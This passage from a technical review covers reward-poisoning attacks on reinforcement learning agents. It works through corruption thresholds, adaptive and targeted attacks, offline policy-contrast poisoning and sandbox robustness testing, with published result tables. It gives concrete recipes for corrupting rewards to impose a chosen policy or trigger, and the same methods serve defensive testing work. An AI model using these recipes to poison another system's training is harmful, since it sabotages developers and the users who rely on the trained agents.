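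### What the same attack could do with rewards

If Foley and colleagues' attacker had controlled rewards instead of images, it would have had a more limited choice of gradients. For each step in a batch, PPO's policy update is approximately the advantage Âₜ multiplied by the gradient of log π(aₜ|sₜ). A false reward changes the number Âₜ but not that gradient, which comes from a state the agent visited and an action it took. As with the critic, the attacker can only combine the gradients of visited samples.

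The attacker can still control the advantages fairly precisely. Each reward also affects the advantages of earlier steps, so changing a single advantage takes two false rewards. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, adding 1 to the reward at step t and subtracting 0.94 from the reward at step t − 1 raises Âₜ by 1 and leaves every other advantage unchanged. This is easy for an attacker who edits a completed batch, but one who has to alter each reward as it arrives would need to know at step t − 1 what would happen next. If the system normalises advantages, they must average zero, so favouring some actions means discouraging others in the same batch.

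Whether this is enough depends on how the target state relates to the training data. Foley and colleagues' first attack used a target state that the agent did not encounter during training. A reward attacker would have to change the agent's behaviour in similar states and rely on the network to generalise, which would probably lower the agent's score. The attacker would also have few chances to reward a rare action. If the agent moves left in 0.1% of its visits to similar states, the attacker can reward that move in only one of every thousand samples from those states.

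The watermark would be harder still. If an input is zero in every training frame, the first-layer weights connected to it receive no gradient, so no reward can change them. A watermark made only of such inputs could still affect the agent through the untrained values of those weights, but the attacker could not directly teach the agent how to respond to it. If the trigger already appears in some training frames, the attacker can avoid this problem by altering the rewards in just those frames.

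FLIP is a reason not to rule out using false rewards to install a trigger that never appears in training. It installed a trigger that was absent from the training images, because the clean images contained enough related features for false labels to teach the association. Rewards would avoid one of FLIP's difficulties, since they can take any value and don't need to be converted into ordinary labels. But Jha and colleagues tested FLIP on image classifiers with fixed datasets, where a false label can push the output in several directions rather than just up or down. A reward version would most plausibly work against an offline agent, and would be much harder to use against an agent that collects its own data.

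Reward attacks transfer to unknown agents more easily than gradient-aligned images do. Foley and colleagues designed their altered images for one network's weights at one moment. A consistent change to the rewards alters the task itself, so any agent that learns the altered task well will tend to learn the attacker's preferred behaviour, whatever its weights. In the two-state example, the false rewards would mislead any learner that correctly solved the problem in the dataset. Keeping a network's weights secret would therefore protect it much better against gradient-aligned images than against simple, consistent false rewards.

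## Estimating how much corruption an attack needs

A consistent false reward changes an agent's behaviour only if it is large enough to change which action looks best. Zhang and colleagues calculated how large it has to be for Q-learning with a table of values, when the attacker can change every reward by at most B. They found a threshold for B below which the attack must fail, and a higher one above which it can succeed.

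### Thresholds for a table of values

The lower threshold comes from the limit on value errors described earlier, which keeps every learned Q-value within B/(1 − γ) of its true value in the long run. To prove this limit, Zhang and colleagues compare the attacked learner with two imaginary learners that take the same steps. One always receives the true reward plus B, and the other the true reward minus B. All three start with the same table. Raising a reward, or the value of the next state, can never lower the result of a Q-learning update, so the attacked learner's values always lie between those of the other two. This holds even though the attacked learner's values may never settle, because the attacker can keep changing tactics. The imaginary learners' values settle at B/(1 − γ) above and below the true values.

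To reverse the ranking of two actions, the attacker has to lower the value of the better one and raise the value of its rival until they cross. Each value can move by at most B/(1 − γ), so the ranking is safe if

B < (1 − γ) × action gap / 2

If B is below this threshold for the smallest gap in any state, the agent eventually learns the correct policy everywhere. A developer worried about one target policy can instead calculate the threshold from the largest gap the attacker would have to reverse. If B is below that threshold, the attacker cannot impose the whole target policy, but might still change some of the agent's choices.

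Zhang and colleagues obtain the upper threshold by constructing an attack. The attacker first decides which Q-values the agent should learn. In each state of interest, these are the true values with the target action raised by some amount u and the other actions lowered by u. The attacker then works backwards to the rewards that would produce them:

false reward for (s,a) = Q′(s,a) − γ × expected value of the best Q′ in the next state

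Here Q′ stands for the chosen values. The first term differs from its true value by at most u and the second by at most γu, so no reward has to change by more than (1 + γ)u. An attacker with limit B can therefore choose u = B/(1 + γ). The target action overtakes its rival when 2u is larger than the gap, which means

B > (1 + γ) × action gap / 2

Ma and colleagues' limits for stored datasets have the same form. The upper threshold is (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times the lower one, or 19 times at γ = 0.9 and 199 at γ = 0.99. For an action gap of 1 and γ = 0.99, an attack must fail if B is below 0.005 and can succeed if B is above 0.995. For values in between, the two formulas don't determine whether an attack can succeed.

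### The five-state chain

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the thresholds with the line of five states that appeared earlier, this time with γ = 0.9. Every move costs 0.1, and reaching the goal at the right-hand end earns 1, so the last move earns 0.9 in total. An agent that moves left from the leftmost state hits a wall and stays where it is. The true values are:

| State | Value of moving right | Value of moving left | Action gap |
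|---|---|---|---|
| Leftmost, at the wall | 0.385 | 0.247 | 0.1385 |
| Second | 0.539 | 0.247 | 0.292 |
| Third | 0.710 | 0.385 | 0.325 |
| Fourth, beside the goal | 0.900 | 0.539 | 0.361 |

The attacker wants the agent to keep walking into the wall in the leftmost state and to move right everywhere else. This requires reversing only one gap, of 0.1385. The safe threshold is therefore 0.1 × 0.1385/2, or 0.0069, and the sufficient threshold is 1.9 × 0.1385/2, or 0.132. If the attacker wanted the agent to move left in every state, the largest gap would be 0.361, and the thresholds would rise to 0.018 and 0.343.

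With B = 0.2, the attacker can shift each value by 0.2/1.9, or about 0.105. At the wall, moving left then has a value of 0.352 and moving right has a value of 0.280. To produce these values, the attacker raises the reward for hitting the wall from −0.1 to about +0.035 and lowers the reward for moving right, away from the wall, from −0.1 to −0.3. The second change uses the full 0.2.

Reaching the upper threshold of 0.132 is sufficient for an attack but not necessary. In simulations of 100,000 steps, Zhang and colleagues' attacks also worked with B = 0.1, so a developer should not assume that values below 0.132 are safe.

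### Why adaptive attacks are faster

The attack just described is fixed, meaning that a given move always gets the same false reward. Zhang and colleagues compared it with adaptive attacks, in which the attacker reads the learner's table at every step. They counted the steps on which the table did not yet favour the target policy and averaged the count over 1,000 runs.

| Attack on the five-state chain | B | Steps off target |
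|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2 | 9,430 |
| Adaptive, designed by hand | 1 | 30.4 |
| Adaptive, best found | 1 | 13 |

The fixed attack is slow because its target policy keeps the agent away from the wall. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, the agent starts beside the goal and learns to move right. It takes a random action 10% of the time, so it moves left on 5% of steps. To reach the wall, it has to move left three more times than it moves right. By their equations, this takes about 8,000 steps on average, so waiting probably accounts for most of the attack's 9,430 steps. Adding a state to the chain would increase the wait to about 150,000 steps.

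The adaptive attack first teaches the agent to walk left to the wall, then to stay there, and finally to move right in the other states. The order matters because if the attacker first taught the agent to move right in the second state, the agent would rarely get past that state to the wall. The attacker therefore starts with the target state farthest from the agent's starting point and preserves each learned behavior while teaching the next.

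At each step, the attacker works out what the agent's table would contain after an update with the true reward, then changes the reward just enough to put the desired action ahead. Suppose the agent moves right from the wall, and the true reward would bring the value of that move to 0.38, while moving left has a value of 0.20. The attacker wants to lower the value of moving right to 0.19. The learning rate in these experiments is 0.9, so the attacker has to change the reward by −0.19/0.9, or about −0.21. At a learning rate of 0.01, the same shift would need a change of −19. A low learning rate makes it much harder to reverse a choice in one visit, although the attacker can still do it gradually.

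The larger B in the table explains only part of the difference in speed. Zhang and colleagues also gave every attack the same limit, B = 2, on chains of 3 to 12 states. The time needed by the best fixed attack grew exponentially with the number of states, while the time needed by the adaptive attacks grew linearly. But adaptive attacks need large changes to be fast, and at B = 0.1 they were no faster than fixed ones.

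The best attack in the table came from a second reinforcement learning agent, which observed the victim's Q-values and chose the false rewards. When this attacking agent learned from scratch, it did not teach the victim all the target actions in any of four tests, probably because it rarely encountered some of the target states. It did better when it started from the hand-designed attack. On one 10 × 10 grid, it imposed the target policy in about 500 steps, compared with about 1,000 for the hand-designed attack alone.

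### When the attacker reaches only some of the rewards

Many attackers can alter only a share of the rewards, such as the clicks from their own accounts. If nothing limits the size of each change, even a tiny share can be enough. *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (Maity and Mitra, 2024) proves this with an example in which one action earns a fixed reward and another loses the same amount. Suppose these rewards are +1 and −1, and the attacker can replace a random 1% of them. Reporting −100 for the good action and +100 for the bad one brings their averages to −0.01 and +0.01, so the learner prefers the bad action. The false values must grow in inverse proportion to the share, so an attacker who reached only 0.1% of the rewards would need values of about 1,000.

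Clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 defeats this particular attack, because the averages become 0.98 and −0.98, which preserves the ranking. Some versions of Q-learning also trim extreme rewards, and *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) achieves an error of order √q, the best possible dependence on the altered share q.

When rewards do have a limited range, the share can go into Zhang and colleagues' safe threshold. Maity and Mitra's 2024 paper proves that ordinary Q-learning converges to the values that correspond to the average corrupted rewards. If the attacker alters a random share q of the rewards for each state and action, by at most B each, the averages move by at most qB. A ranking is then safe if

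qB < (1 − γ) × action gap / 2

For the news site, B is 1. With γ = 0.9 and q = 1%, only action gaps above 0.2 are safe, which is a large gap for a site with click rates of 3% or 4%. If the fake accounts supply 20% of the views in one town, only gaps above 4 are safe there.

### What a limit on reward size can prevent

A limited reward range can make it impossible to impose some target policies with little corruption. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) shows this with an example that has two states and two-step episodes. At each step, the agent can stay in its state or switch to the other one. Staying earns 0.25 in the first state and 0.6 in the second, and switching earns 1 from either state. All rewards, whether true or altered by the attacker, must lie between 0 and 1.

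The attacker wants the agent always to stay, and can alter a reward only when the agent disobeys. An agent that starts in the first state and stays there earns 0.25 twice, or 0.5. If it switches and then stays in the second state, it earns at least 0.6, even if the attacker reduces the reward for switching to zero. The attacker can't alter that 0.6, because the agent earns it by staying. The agent therefore earns more by switching, whatever the attacker does.

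Rangi and colleagues list reward-only attacks with limited rewards as "infeasible", but this depends on the rule against altering rewards for the target actions. Without that rule, the attacker could raise the reward for staying in the first state from 0.25 to 0.31, so that staying would earn 0.62, enough to beat 0.6. The attacker would then have to add a total of 0.12 to the rewards in every episode until training ended, or 120,000 over a million episodes.

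The rule keeps the total change to the rewards small because, as in Jun and colleagues' bandit attack, the learner soon rarely chooses the actions whose rewards are altered. A learner's mistakes are usually measured by regret, the total reward it loses compared with always following the best policy. The best learners have regret that grows roughly with √T over T episodes. Rangi and colleagues show that if rewards have no upper or lower limit, an attacker can impose any target policy on such a learner with a total change that also grows roughly with √T. For a million episodes, √T is 1,000, although the actual total also depends on constants and on the length of the episodes. In the two-state example, a false reward of −0.2 for switching would be enough to impose the target policy, since −0.2 + 0.6 is less than 0.5.

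This attacker doesn't need to know the environment in advance. It estimates the average rewards as the agent collects them, and ignores how actions lead from state to state. To compensate, it makes each penalty large enough to outweigh the best possible rewards in the rest of the episode. Long episodes therefore require very large false rewards, so a range check on incoming rewards would stop this version of the attack.

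An attacker who can also change the agent's actions can succeed within the limited reward range. Whenever the agent chooses a non-target action, the attacker carries out the target action instead and reports a reward of zero. To the agent, the non-target action appears to lead to the same next states as the target action but earn less. The total corruption again grows roughly with √T. A reward limit therefore gives less protection if the attacker can also interfere with the commands the agent sends, for example to a robot.

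### A test for whether a cheap attack exists

In the two-state example, the obstacle is the reward range. Shared weights can create similar obstacles, as in the recommender that could never rank its middle article first. The 2026 test by Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues detects these obstacles in linear Markov decision processes, where each state-action pair has a list of d features, φ(s,a). The reward is a weighted sum of these features, φ(s,a)·θ, and the probabilities of the next states are also linear in them. The Q-values are therefore weighted sums of the same features.

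The test looks for false reward weights θ† that make the target policy π† best by the largest possible margin ε:

maximise ε, subject to

1. Q†(s,π†(s)) ≥ Q†(s,a) + ε for every state s that the target policy reaches and every other action a
2. φ(s,π†(s))·θ† = φ(s,π†(s))·θ for every state s that the target policy reaches
3. ‖θ†‖ ≤ √d

Q† is the Q-values under the false rewards, and each step of the episode has its own weights. The first condition requires each target action's Q-value to exceed that of every other action by at least ε, except in states the agent would never enter while following the target policy. The second keeps the true reward for every target action, so the attacker corrupts no rewards while the agent follows that policy. The third limits the size of the false weights, and so of the false rewards. The problem is convex because the Q-values depend linearly on the false weights.

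A one-step problem with two features shows how the geometry can block an attack. Suppose the true weights are (0.6, 0.4) and the target action has features (0.5, 0), so its reward is 0.3. The second condition then fixes the first weight at 0.6, so the attacker can change only the second weight.

| Features of the rival actions | Largest margin | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | +0.64 | Lower the second weight until the rival looks worse |
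| (1, 0) | −0.3 | Nothing, because the rival's reward depends only on the first weight |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5) | 0 | Lower one rival, but only by raising the other |

If the margin ε is positive, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues' attacker leaves the reward unchanged when the agent acts as the attacker wants and uses the false weights whenever it deviates. Each deviation lowers the agent's apparent reward by at least ε, so the number of episodes with deviations is at most the agent's regret divided by ε. With a regret of 1,000, for example, a margin of 0.1 allows at most 10,000 such episodes, and a margin of 0.01 allows 100,000. The attack is "cheap" in the sense that the average corruption per episode shrinks towards zero for any learner whose average regret per episode does.

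If the margin is zero or negative, at least one standard learner cannot be made to follow the target policy with only a small amount of corruption. The proof uses LSVI-UCB, an algorithm that fits linear Q-values and adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. Suppose a small amount of corruption did make this learner follow the target policy in almost every episode. The learner would then have plenty of nearly uncorrupted data on the target actions, so it would estimate their values almost correctly. To keep choosing those actions, it would need weights that agree with the true rewards on them and still rank them first. But when the margin is zero or negative, no such weights rank them first by a positive margin. LSVI-UCB has no special defence against poisoning, although the proof uses a version with stronger regularisation than usual.

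Rangi and colleagues' two-state example has a margin of −0.1, the difference between 0.5 and 0.6. In a problem with a separate feature for each state-action pair and a limit B on each change, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues connect the margin to Zhang and colleagues' upper threshold:

ε = 2(B − upper threshold)/(1 + γ)

For the five-state chain with B = 0.2, this gives 0.072, the same lead that moving left had over moving right under the false rewards in the earlier calculation.

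That fixed attack doesn't keep the total corruption small, however, because it also raises the reward for hitting the wall and has to keep doing so. If the attacker left the rewards for target moves alone, an agent that stayed at the wall would lose 0.1 on every step forever, which has a value of −1. To make moving right from the wall look even worse, the attacker would have to change its reward by about −1.39. The attacker can therefore choose between small changes that never end and much larger ones that become rare. A cap on B makes the larger changes harder, while a cap on the total change makes the endless small ones harder.

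A "robust" result rules out only attacks that use little corruption to teach the agent one particular target policy. An attacker might still succeed with little corruption by choosing a different target policy or aiming only for poor performance. The result also gives little assurance when a supplier controls the simulator, since the supplier can alter every reward for the whole run with no extra effort.

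### How well the test predicted attacks

The control tasks in the experiments are not linear, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues used a method called CTRL, which trains a neural network to find features that make a task approximately linear. For each task, they collected 100 learned representations that the test classed as vulnerable and 100 that it classed as robust. They attacked a learner on each representation for up to 20,000 episodes. They tried to make the simulated Half-Cheetah robot run backwards, the car in MountainCar climb the wrong hill, and the pendulum stay at 90 degrees instead of upright.

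Each prediction was checked against whether the attacker's total corruption of the rewards grew more slowly than a straight line fitted to its early growth, and whether the agent learned the behaviour the attacker wanted. The table gives the percentage of cases that matched the prediction.

| Task | Vulnerable: spending slowed | Vulnerable: behaviour learned | Robust: spending did not slow | Robust: behaviour not learned |
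|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The test was more reliable when it predicted danger than when it predicted safety. Some of its apparent mistakes in predicting safety may be measurement errors, because the criteria for a successful attack were simple. In MountainCar, an attack counted as successful if the car's average position was left of its starting point, which could happen without the car learning to climb the left-hand hill.

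The researchers ran CTRL repeatedly, stopping it early and tuning its settings by hand, until they had enough vulnerable and robust cases. The even split between the two therefore does not show how common either kind is. CTRL's representations become more alike as training goes on, so some of the robust ones may be robust because their training was stopped early.

A separate experiment tested how sensitive the test is to errors in its inputs, using artificial linear problems with 20 states and 5 actions. Noise in the reward weights changed at most 2% of the results when the margin was more than 0.1 from zero in either direction. When the margin was closer to zero, the highest noise level left only 60% of the results unchanged. Noise in the transition probabilities never changed the result, but even slight noise in the features often did. This sensitivity to feature noise matters for neural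 networks because their features are learned and differ between training runs.

### What carries over to neural networks

Neither set of results gives a guarantee for an ordinary deep agent. Zhang and colleagues' proof assumes a learner that stores its values in a table and visits every state and action repeatedly. A neural critic's value errors can exceed the proof's limit, as the earlier example with missing data showed. Weight sharing can also make the attack harder, as in the one-step problem above. The tabular thresholds can so be too high or too low for a network, and no general correction is known.

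Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues state that when their test is run on a learned representation, the result might not hold for the original environment. The features that feed into a DQN agent's final layer may not meet the test's requirements. That layer is linear, but the test also requires the transition probabilities to be linear in the features, and DQN does not train them for that. The features also keep changing during training, partly in response to the rewards, so features that are robust at one checkpoint may not be robust later.

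Zhang and colleagues tried an adaptive attack, learned by a second reinforcement learning agent, on a small DQN agent that had already learned to balance a pole on a cart. The DQN agent earned 1 for each step until the pole fell. A simple attack that subtracts 1.1 from each reward turns this into a loss of 0.1 per step, so the agent does better by letting the pole fall. The adaptive attack ruined the DQN agent's performance much faster than the simple one. But the researchers had frozen every layer of the network except the last, so this was an attack on a linear critic with fixed features.

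For a large network, the thresholds are most useful for comparing designs and deciding which behaviours to test first. A developer can use several clean training runs to estimate the action gaps in the states where a wrong action would do the most harm. If the estimates differ between runs by as much as the gap itself, they are too uncertain to support a safety claim. The smallest gap over all states is rarely informative, because a large task almost always contains a state where two actions have nearly equal value.

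Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that good actions are much better than bad ones. This helps only if the gap grows relative to what the attacker can change. Multiplying every reward by ten widens the gap tenfold, but if the attacker alters rewards before the multiplication, their changes also grow tenfold. One way to widen the relative gap is to add a penalty for a dangerous action, which the training code computes from data the attacker can't reach.

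## Testing a run for lost performance or an imposed policy

No formula gives the amount of reward corruption a deep agent can withstand, so a developer has to measure it. This means training copies of the agent in a sandbox, a closed copy of the training system, while a test program attacks their rewards. Several published attacks suit this purpose, and the simplest need only a few lines of code between the environment and the learner.

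### Setting up the test

At each step, the test program writes the true reward to a separate log, passes the altered reward to the learner and counts how much of the attack budget it has used. The developer then scores the agent on true rewards in new episodes with the attack switched off.

The clean baseline should be a set of runs with no attack that use the same code, settings and training length as the other runs. A published score is a poor substitute because results can depend on the code. Xu and colleagues found that, without an attack, PPO learned a simulated swimming task less well in another group's code than in their own.

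The developer should fix the attack budgets in advance and use the same budgets for every attack. Xu and colleagues allowed large changes to single rewards in their tests. In Hopper, a one-legged robot task, a good agent earns about 4 per step, and the attacker could change a reward by up to 25. Across their eight tasks, B, the limit on the change to a single reward, was three to seven times the range of average reward per step. In two tasks, E, the limit on the total change per episode, was also larger than the whole range of possible episode totals. When they tried small values of B, the attacks had little effect. A developer whose system rejects rewards outside a narrow range should test with that range, because the published results may overstate the danger to that system.

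Testing an attack takes several runs with different random seeds. Published tests usually average five or ten runs, but the average can hide large differences between them. In one of the Hopper tests described below, the average score under attack was 2,220 and the spread between runs was 1,134. The paper labels this spread "variance", but its size suggests a standard deviation, which would mean that the attack ruined some runs and barely affected others.

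The choice of score also matters. Xu and colleagues report the performance of the best policy the agent had at any point in training, which is a demanding test for the attacker. Other researchers report the final policy's performance or the average reward during training. A low training average may only mean that the agent learned slowly, so recording all three is useful.

### Attacks that need no knowledge of the learner

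Xu and colleagues compare three attacks. The random-time attack adds the same amount, B, to the reward at randomly chosen steps. If B = 25 and 1% of steps are altered, the average reward shifts by 0.25 for every action. This leaves the ranking of actions unchanged, unless the agent can gain by making episodes longer or shorter.

The action-evasion attack makes the agent avoid one action in every state. The attacker picks a policy at random, for example an untrained neural network, and subtracts B from the reward whenever the agent does what that policy would do. In a maze, this effectively forbids one random direction at each junction. If the way out passes through ten junctions with four directions each, the chance that the attacker leaves the correct direction open at all ten is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%.

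In an open field, the agent could take a route that avoids the forbidden moves. The action-inducing attack handles this case by penalising every action except the one the random policy would choose. The agent learns to follow the random policy, which is unlikely to lead anywhere useful. When actions are continuous, such as the forces on a robot's joints, action evasion penalises all actions within a set distance of the random policy's action, and action inducing penalises all actions beyond that distance.

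Like Jun and colleagues' bandit attack, action evasion and action inducing change few rewards once they start to work, because the attacker alters a reward only when the agent takes a penalised action. Suppose an agent has four actions and picks one at random on 10% of steps. After it has learned to avoid the penalised actions, it takes them only by chance, on 2.5% of steps under action evasion (one penalised action) and 7.5% under action inducing (three). Agents usually explore less as training goes on, so these shares fall further. Xu and colleagues confirmed that agents in MountainCar, a task in which a weak car has to rock its way up a hill, rarely took a penalised action after the first few rounds of training.

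The attacker needs very little computing power because it only stores one policy and looks up that policy's action in the current state.

### How much damage these attacks did

Xu and colleagues tested the attacks ten times each on four tasks with discrete actions (CartPole, LunarLander, MountainCar and Acrobot) and four simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Swimmer). Two versions of DQN learned the discrete tasks, and SAC, PPO, DDPG and TD3 learned to control the robots. The attacker could alter between 0.5% and 20% of steps, depending on the task. In most cases, the action evasion and action inducing attacks greatly reduced the score, while the random-time attack had little effect.

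The results for Hopper show how suddenly an agent can fail. Without an attack, SAC scored 3,496 and TD3 scored 3,502.

| Learner and attack | 0.1% of steps altered | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, random-time | 3,468 | 3,414 | 3,355 | 3,492 |
| SAC, action evasion | 3,463 | 3,335 | 2,220 | 55 |
| SAC, action inducing | 3,397 | 3,489 | 2,224 | 2,901 |
| TD3, random-time | 3,580 | 3,524 | 3,482 | 3,021 |
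| TD3, action evasion | 3,443 | 2,845 | 159 | 23 |
| TD3, action inducing | 3,452 | 3,072 | 963 | 1,501 |

Under action evasion, TD3 kept most of its score when 0.5% of steps were altered but lost almost all of it at 1%. This is probably because a small attack budget runs out before the agent has learned to avoid the penalised actions, and clean rewards then undo the damage. A test at a single budget can easily miss this threshold, so the developer should test several.

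Neither attack was consistently stronger. Action evasion did much more damage to DDPG on HalfCheetah, while action inducing did more to dueling DQN, a DQN variant with a modified network, on MountainCar. Both failed against dueling DQN on LunarLander, where Xu and colleagues suggest that their assumptions about the learner may not have held. The attacks rely on the agent reliably finding a nearly optimal policy for whatever rewards it receives, so an agent may survive them because it learns poorly. This is another reason to check the clean baseline before calling an agent robust.

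A developer can also run a stronger version of action evasion that penalises the actions of a well-trained policy instead of a random one, so the agent learns to avoid good actions specifically. Xu and colleagues found that this usually did much more damage. A real attacker may not have a well-trained policy, but the developer already has one from the clean runs.

### Imposing a chosen policy

An attacker who has a particular behaviour in mind can use that behaviour in place of the random policy. Xu and Singh (2023), in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make the penalty grow with the distance between the agent's action and the target policy's action:

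false reward = r − B × d(a, π†(s))

Here π† is the target policy, and the distance d runs from 0 for the same action to 1 for the most distant one. For discrete actions, d is 1 whenever the actions differ. For continuous actions, the agent can learn which way to move from the gradual penalty. With a fixed penalty outside some radius, it can't learn this until it happens to get close, and a fixed penalty worked less well in the paper's tests. The method is called an "adaptive target attack", although the penalty does not depend on what the agent has learned.

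The experiments used random, half-trained and expert target policies, with results averaged over ten runs for each. The table gives some of the results. Distances are averaged over all of training, including the early part when the agent had not yet learned the target.

| Task and learner | Target policy | Distance without attack | Distance under attack | Average change per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
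| Acrobot, double dueling DQN | Random | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Acrobot, double dueling DQN | Expert | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| CartPole, dueling DQN | Expert | 0.44 | 0.24 | 1.20 |
| Hopper, DDPG | Random | 0.42 | 0.08 | 1.6 |
| Hopper, DDPG | Expert | 0.52 | 0.21 | 4.2 |
| Walker2d, SAC | Expert | 0.54 | 0.30 | 9.0 |

In Acrobot, the agents normally departed from the random target policy on 68% of steps, and the attack reduced this to 2%. The robot tasks needed much more corruption. The expert policy for Walker2d earns about 4.6 per step, and the average change of 9.0 is about twice that. Anyone who compared the altered rewards with the usual ones would notice a change that large.

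The imposed behaviour also outlasted the attack. Xu and Singh gave some attackers a limited total budget, and the agents stayed close to the target policy long after the budget ran out because they seldom tried other actions. An attacker that also rewarded the target actions did worse, because it had to alter the reward at every step and used up its budget early. The developer should therefore continue some runs on clean rewards after the attack ends and measure how long the agent takes to recover.

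Testers can't detect an imposed policy from an ordinary score if the policy performs well. The attacker may care about only one habit of an expert policy, such as an unsafe manoeuvre, and want the agent to do everything else properly. The test has to measure how often the agent takes the target actions in the states that matter, and compare that rate with the rate for clean agents, since good policies resemble each other. In Acrobot, clean agents agreed with the expert target on two-thirds of steps.

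### Predicting the learner's next update

Sun, Huo and Huang (2020), in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*, take the opposite approach and give the attacker a detailed picture of the learner. Their attack waits for each complete batch of experience and then works as follows:

1. The attacker copies the learner's policy. If the weights are secret, it trains an imitation with the same algorithm on the same data.
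2. It trains its own critic on the true rewards, so that it can tell good updates from bad ones.
3. It searches for false rewards, within a limit on the average change, that would make the learner's next policy as bad as possible.
4. It estimates how far these rewards would move the policy compared with clean ones, and sends them only if the effect is unusually large.

The last step saves the budget for moments when the learner is easy to mislead. An attacker who can still poison 100 of the next 500 batches attacks when the predicted effect is in the top 20% of those seen so far.

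Sun and colleagues tested PPO and three other on-policy algorithms on five tasks, with ten seeds each. Carefully chosen false rewards did more damage than random changes, and carefully choosing when to attack did even more in almost all cases. The attack was weaker when the attacker had to imitate the policy, but it still worked. It also taught agents to always go right in CartPole and LunarLander. Random changes sometimes helped the learner, so a test with random noise can make an agent look better than it does on clean rewards.

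This extra knowledge did not guarantee a stronger attack. Xu and colleagues compared action evasion with the imitating version on Swimmer, using a PPO learner and Sun and colleagues' budget rules. The figures are average rewards per episode during training, over ten runs.

| Attack on Swimmer | Average reward |
|---|---|
| None | 30.07 |
| Sun and colleagues' attack, with an imitated policy | 25.49 |
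| Action evasion with a random policy | 14.75 |
| Action evasion with a half-trained policy | 7.08 |
| Action evasion with an expert policy | −2.16 |

Action evasion took 136 seconds of compute time for 600 episodes, and the other attack took 7,050. These times come from one task and one algorithm, and the comparison leaves out the stronger, learner-aware version, which uses the learner's weights. Still, action evasion is the sensible attack to run first. The learner-aware attack is most useful for judging what an insider could do, and in a sandbox the developer can give it the real weights.

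### Fixed datasets

Offline agents are harder to mislead in one respect, because they train on whatever good actions the dataset contains, whereas an online attacker can keep an agent away from good actions. Offline algorithms are also usually pessimistic, meaning they avoid actions the data do not cover.

Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024), in *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, designed the policy contrast attack around this pessimism. The attack tries to reverse the ranking of the policies supported by the data. The attacker first trains an agent on the dataset with every reward's sign reversed, which yields a bad policy that the learner would still treat as familiar. It then trains several good policies (five in the experiments), each time penalising those already found so that the next will be different. Finally, it raises the rewards of recorded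 actions close to the bad policy and sets a low reward for the remaining actions that are close to any good policy.

The tests used D4RL, a standard collection of datasets for simulated robots. The attacker never used the same algorithm as the learner, and every attack had the budget needed to flip the signs of a random 30% of the rewards. The last two columns give scores for versions of the online attacks adapted to penalise or promote the actions of random policies. Each score is an average over five runs, on a scale where an expert gets about 100.

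| Dataset and learner | Clean | Random flips | Policy contrast | Penalise random policy | Promote random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium and expert data, TD3-BC | 91.0 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 81.3 | 89.0 |
| Hopper, medium and expert data, TD3-BC | 105.9 | 99.8 | 82.1 | 97.4 | 88.2 |
| HalfCheetah, replay data, IQL | 44.3 | 43.5 | 37.8 | 43.9 | 1.7 |
| Walker2d, medium data, CQL | 81.8 | 77.4 | 73.1 | 80.1 | 77.5 |
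| Walker2d, replay data, IQL | 80.2 | 78.7 | 31.9 | 37.5 | 60.2 |
| Hopper, replay data, CQL | 85.2 | 25.1 | 30.3 | 19.2 | 86.1 |

Policy contrast reduced scores the most on four of the six datasets, but testing with it alone would have missed the worst result in the table, a drop from 44.3 to 1.7 on HalfCheetah when the attack promoted a random policy. Random flips reduced the agents' total score over the six datasets by 15% relative to clean training, and policy contrast reduced it by 32%. Taking the worst result for each dataset gives a reduction of 42%.

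An agent can also do well in such a test because of its data. When Xu and colleagues (2024) reversed every reward in the medium Walker2d dataset, the score fell only from 81.8 to 67.7. A single, moderately good policy had produced all of that data, so an agent that stays close to it will walk fairly well whatever the rewards are. Walker2d replay data came from many stages of learning, and the same reversal cut the score of an agent trained on it from 80.2 to −0.2. A developer can therefore infer little about one dataset from a result on another, even for the same robot.

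Halving the largest allowed change while keeping the total the same did not weaken policy contrast. The attacker could spread the change over more records, and the agents did slightly worse. The attack harmed all four learners compared on one poisoned Hopper dataset, but the AWAC algorithm kept much more of its performance than the others.

### Why passing a reward-flipping test proves little

Researchers who develop robust training methods often test them by reversing the signs of some rewards. The test sounds severe, and reversing every reward usually is. But flipping a random share q of the rewards changes the average reward for an action from r to

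(1 − q)r + q(−r) = (1 − 2q)r

With q at 30%, actions that earn 1.0 and 0.8 appear to earn 0.40 and 0.32 on average. Every reward shrinks by the same factor, so the better action and the better policy still rank higher. The flips also add noise, which a learner can average out with enough data. They reverse the ranking only when q is above 50%.

In the online setting, Xu and colleagues tested an attacker who flips every reward until the budget runs out. With a budget of 1% of steps, the attack can end very early in training, and the agent then learns from clean rewards. TD3 still scored 3,157 on Hopper, even though the size of each change was unlimited. Action evasion altered the same number of steps and reduced the score to 159, despite a limit on the size of each change. SAC scored slightly higher with the flips than without them.

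Failing the flipping test is more informative than passing it. Random flips cut CQL's score on Hopper's replay data from 85.2 to 25.1, so the test can reveal a fragile combination of learner and data. It takes little enough computation to keep as one attack among several.

### Fine-tuning and federated training

Some developers train an agent offline and then continue training it online. In *Poisoning Offline Reinforcement Learning to Promote Distributional Shift in Online Finetuning*, Yu, Kang and Zhang poisoned the offline rewards so that the damage appeared only in the online stage. Their main victim agent was trained offline with CQL, which is designed to give low values to actions missing from the data, and then online with SAC.

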